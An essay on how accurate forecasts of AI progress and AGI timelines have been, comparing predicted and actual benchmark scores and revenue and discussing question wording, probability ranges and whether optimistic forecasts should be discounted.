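*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, also forecast AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a forum post from mid-2026, rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind.

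### A mixed year

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so one might expect their forecasts for 2025 to have greatly overestimated progress.

| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
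| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters underestimated how fast revenue and hacking would advance, overestimated the pace for software and public concern, and were almost exactly right on mathematics. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to beliefs about long-term risk. So far, then, accuracy in predicting next year's test scores is little help in judging whose forecasts for 2040 are right.

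Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found that forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all 69 questions, they showed no bias.

The errors found in newer gradings don't all run in one direction either. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own year-ahead forecasts, made from 2018 to 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, reviews forecasts the blogger made in January. By early March, her estimate of how long a software task AI could complete looked too conservative. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She at first thought this forecast had clearly failed, then decided the evidence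 was more ambiguous.

### Tests, trends and feedback

The errors in forecasts like Simon's are a poor guide to forecasts of benchmark scores, which can be checked within months. Armstrong and colleagues cite research showing that experts judge badly when a task is unique and they get little feedback. Forecasters in 1957 were in that position, because they could not have made a hundred forecasts about thinking machines and learned from the results.

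In 2021 Steinhardt expected even less progress on MATH than the superforecasters did, and his forecasts proved too low. The ranges he gave in mid-2022 for July 2023 were more accurate, with the scores falling fairly near the middle, at his 41st percentile for MATH and his 66th for MMLU. Raising these new forecasts by as much as the old ones had needed would probably have made them less accurate.

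For measurable tasks, recent results on the same measure are better for correcting forecasts than the history of chess. In the 2022 tournament, a formula that extended the current trend did better than the individual forecasters, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The result therefore doesn't prove that trends will hold for AI.

General intelligence has no comparable measure, and its definition requires many abilities at once. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about a system that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Suppose such a system needs ten abilities, each with an 80 per cent chance of arriving by a given date. If they are independent, the chance of having all ten by then is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent.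 Because one advance often brings several abilities together, the true figure would be between 11 and 80 per cent. A forecaster can therefore underestimate progress on most of the abilities and still expect general intelligence too soon.

Forecasts of machine intelligence as a whole also depend on how the question is worded. Alexander notes that respondents to the 2016 survey gave a median date of 2061 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, but 2138 when asked the same thing about every occupation. Since the wording alone moved the date by 77 years, no correction for optimism can be accurate to within a decade.

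### A range instead of a date

In the expert panel's 2026 forecast for AGI, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that they will agree by 2039, a 50 per cent chance by 2050 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The forecast is often shortened to "2050", but multiplying each of these conditional chances by 0.8 gives rough overall chances of 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

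The fixed factor does not work here. Multiplying the 24-year wait from 2026 to 2050 by four gives 2122, but the forecast is about what happens if AGI arrives before 2100.

A range should instead be widened at both ends, since past errors went in both directions. Good gave ranges in 1959 and 1970, and both were too narrow. In 2022, AI researchers gave eight of the nine graded milestones less than a 10 per cent chance of coming as early as they did.

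Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for rather than dates to plan around. (They say that language models wrote most of the first draft, which people then checked and revised.) They point out that defence planners prepare for plausible events that would have serious consequences, without first agreeing on how likely those events are. The advice is sound for a government that can afford to prepare for several futures, but the government still needs probabilities to decide how much to spend on each.

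### One late technology

Chess is an especially risky basis for a general correction because it is only one case. The 2022 tournament shows that a correction drawn from one field can fail badly in another. The forecasters who underestimated AI were much too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the specialists' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the specialists $3.50.

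Forecasters overestimated carbon capture. A reader who concluded that forecasters overrate new technology, and lowered their AI forecasts to correct for it, would have made those forecasts less accurate, because they were already too low.

### Is there still a case for discounting optimism?

There is a reasonable case for correcting current forecasts of general machine intelligence. Forecasters have been naming dates for it since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed without a machine that clearly qualifies. Good test scores aren't enough to dismiss this case, because tests tend to be tidier than real work. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems have clear goals and quick feedback, unlike research on millions of lines of code. The AI Futures Project found that AI was speeding up AI research less than its scenario had assumed, and its forecasters moved their dates later during 2025.

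Until general machine intelligence exists, a forecast of it can fail by being too early but not by being too late, so the failures on record could hardly be of any other kind. In the collection that AI Impacts cleaned up, the median date by which forecasters thought AI more likely than not was 2037. If AI arrived that year, about half the dates would fall after it, and the best guesses among them would count as too pessimistic. Some well-known pessimists have already changed their minds. Planned Obsolescence reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything remotely like a human mind, but said by 2023 that the speed of progress had caught him completely off guard.

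The reply is right that the failures don't measure how optimistic people are, but there is still evidence that people who volunteer forecasts name earlier dates than people who answer surveys. A reader could reasonably add about ten years to a volunteered forecast and nothing to the median of a survey. If someone announces in 2026 that AGI will arrive in 2030, this turns a wait of 4 years into 14, which is nearly the same effect as applying the factor from chess. For a forecast of 2050, it turns 24 years into 34, a factor of only 1.4.

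Even that adjustment is small compared with how much survey results can change in a year. Sarma and colleagues report that between 2022 and 2023, the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.
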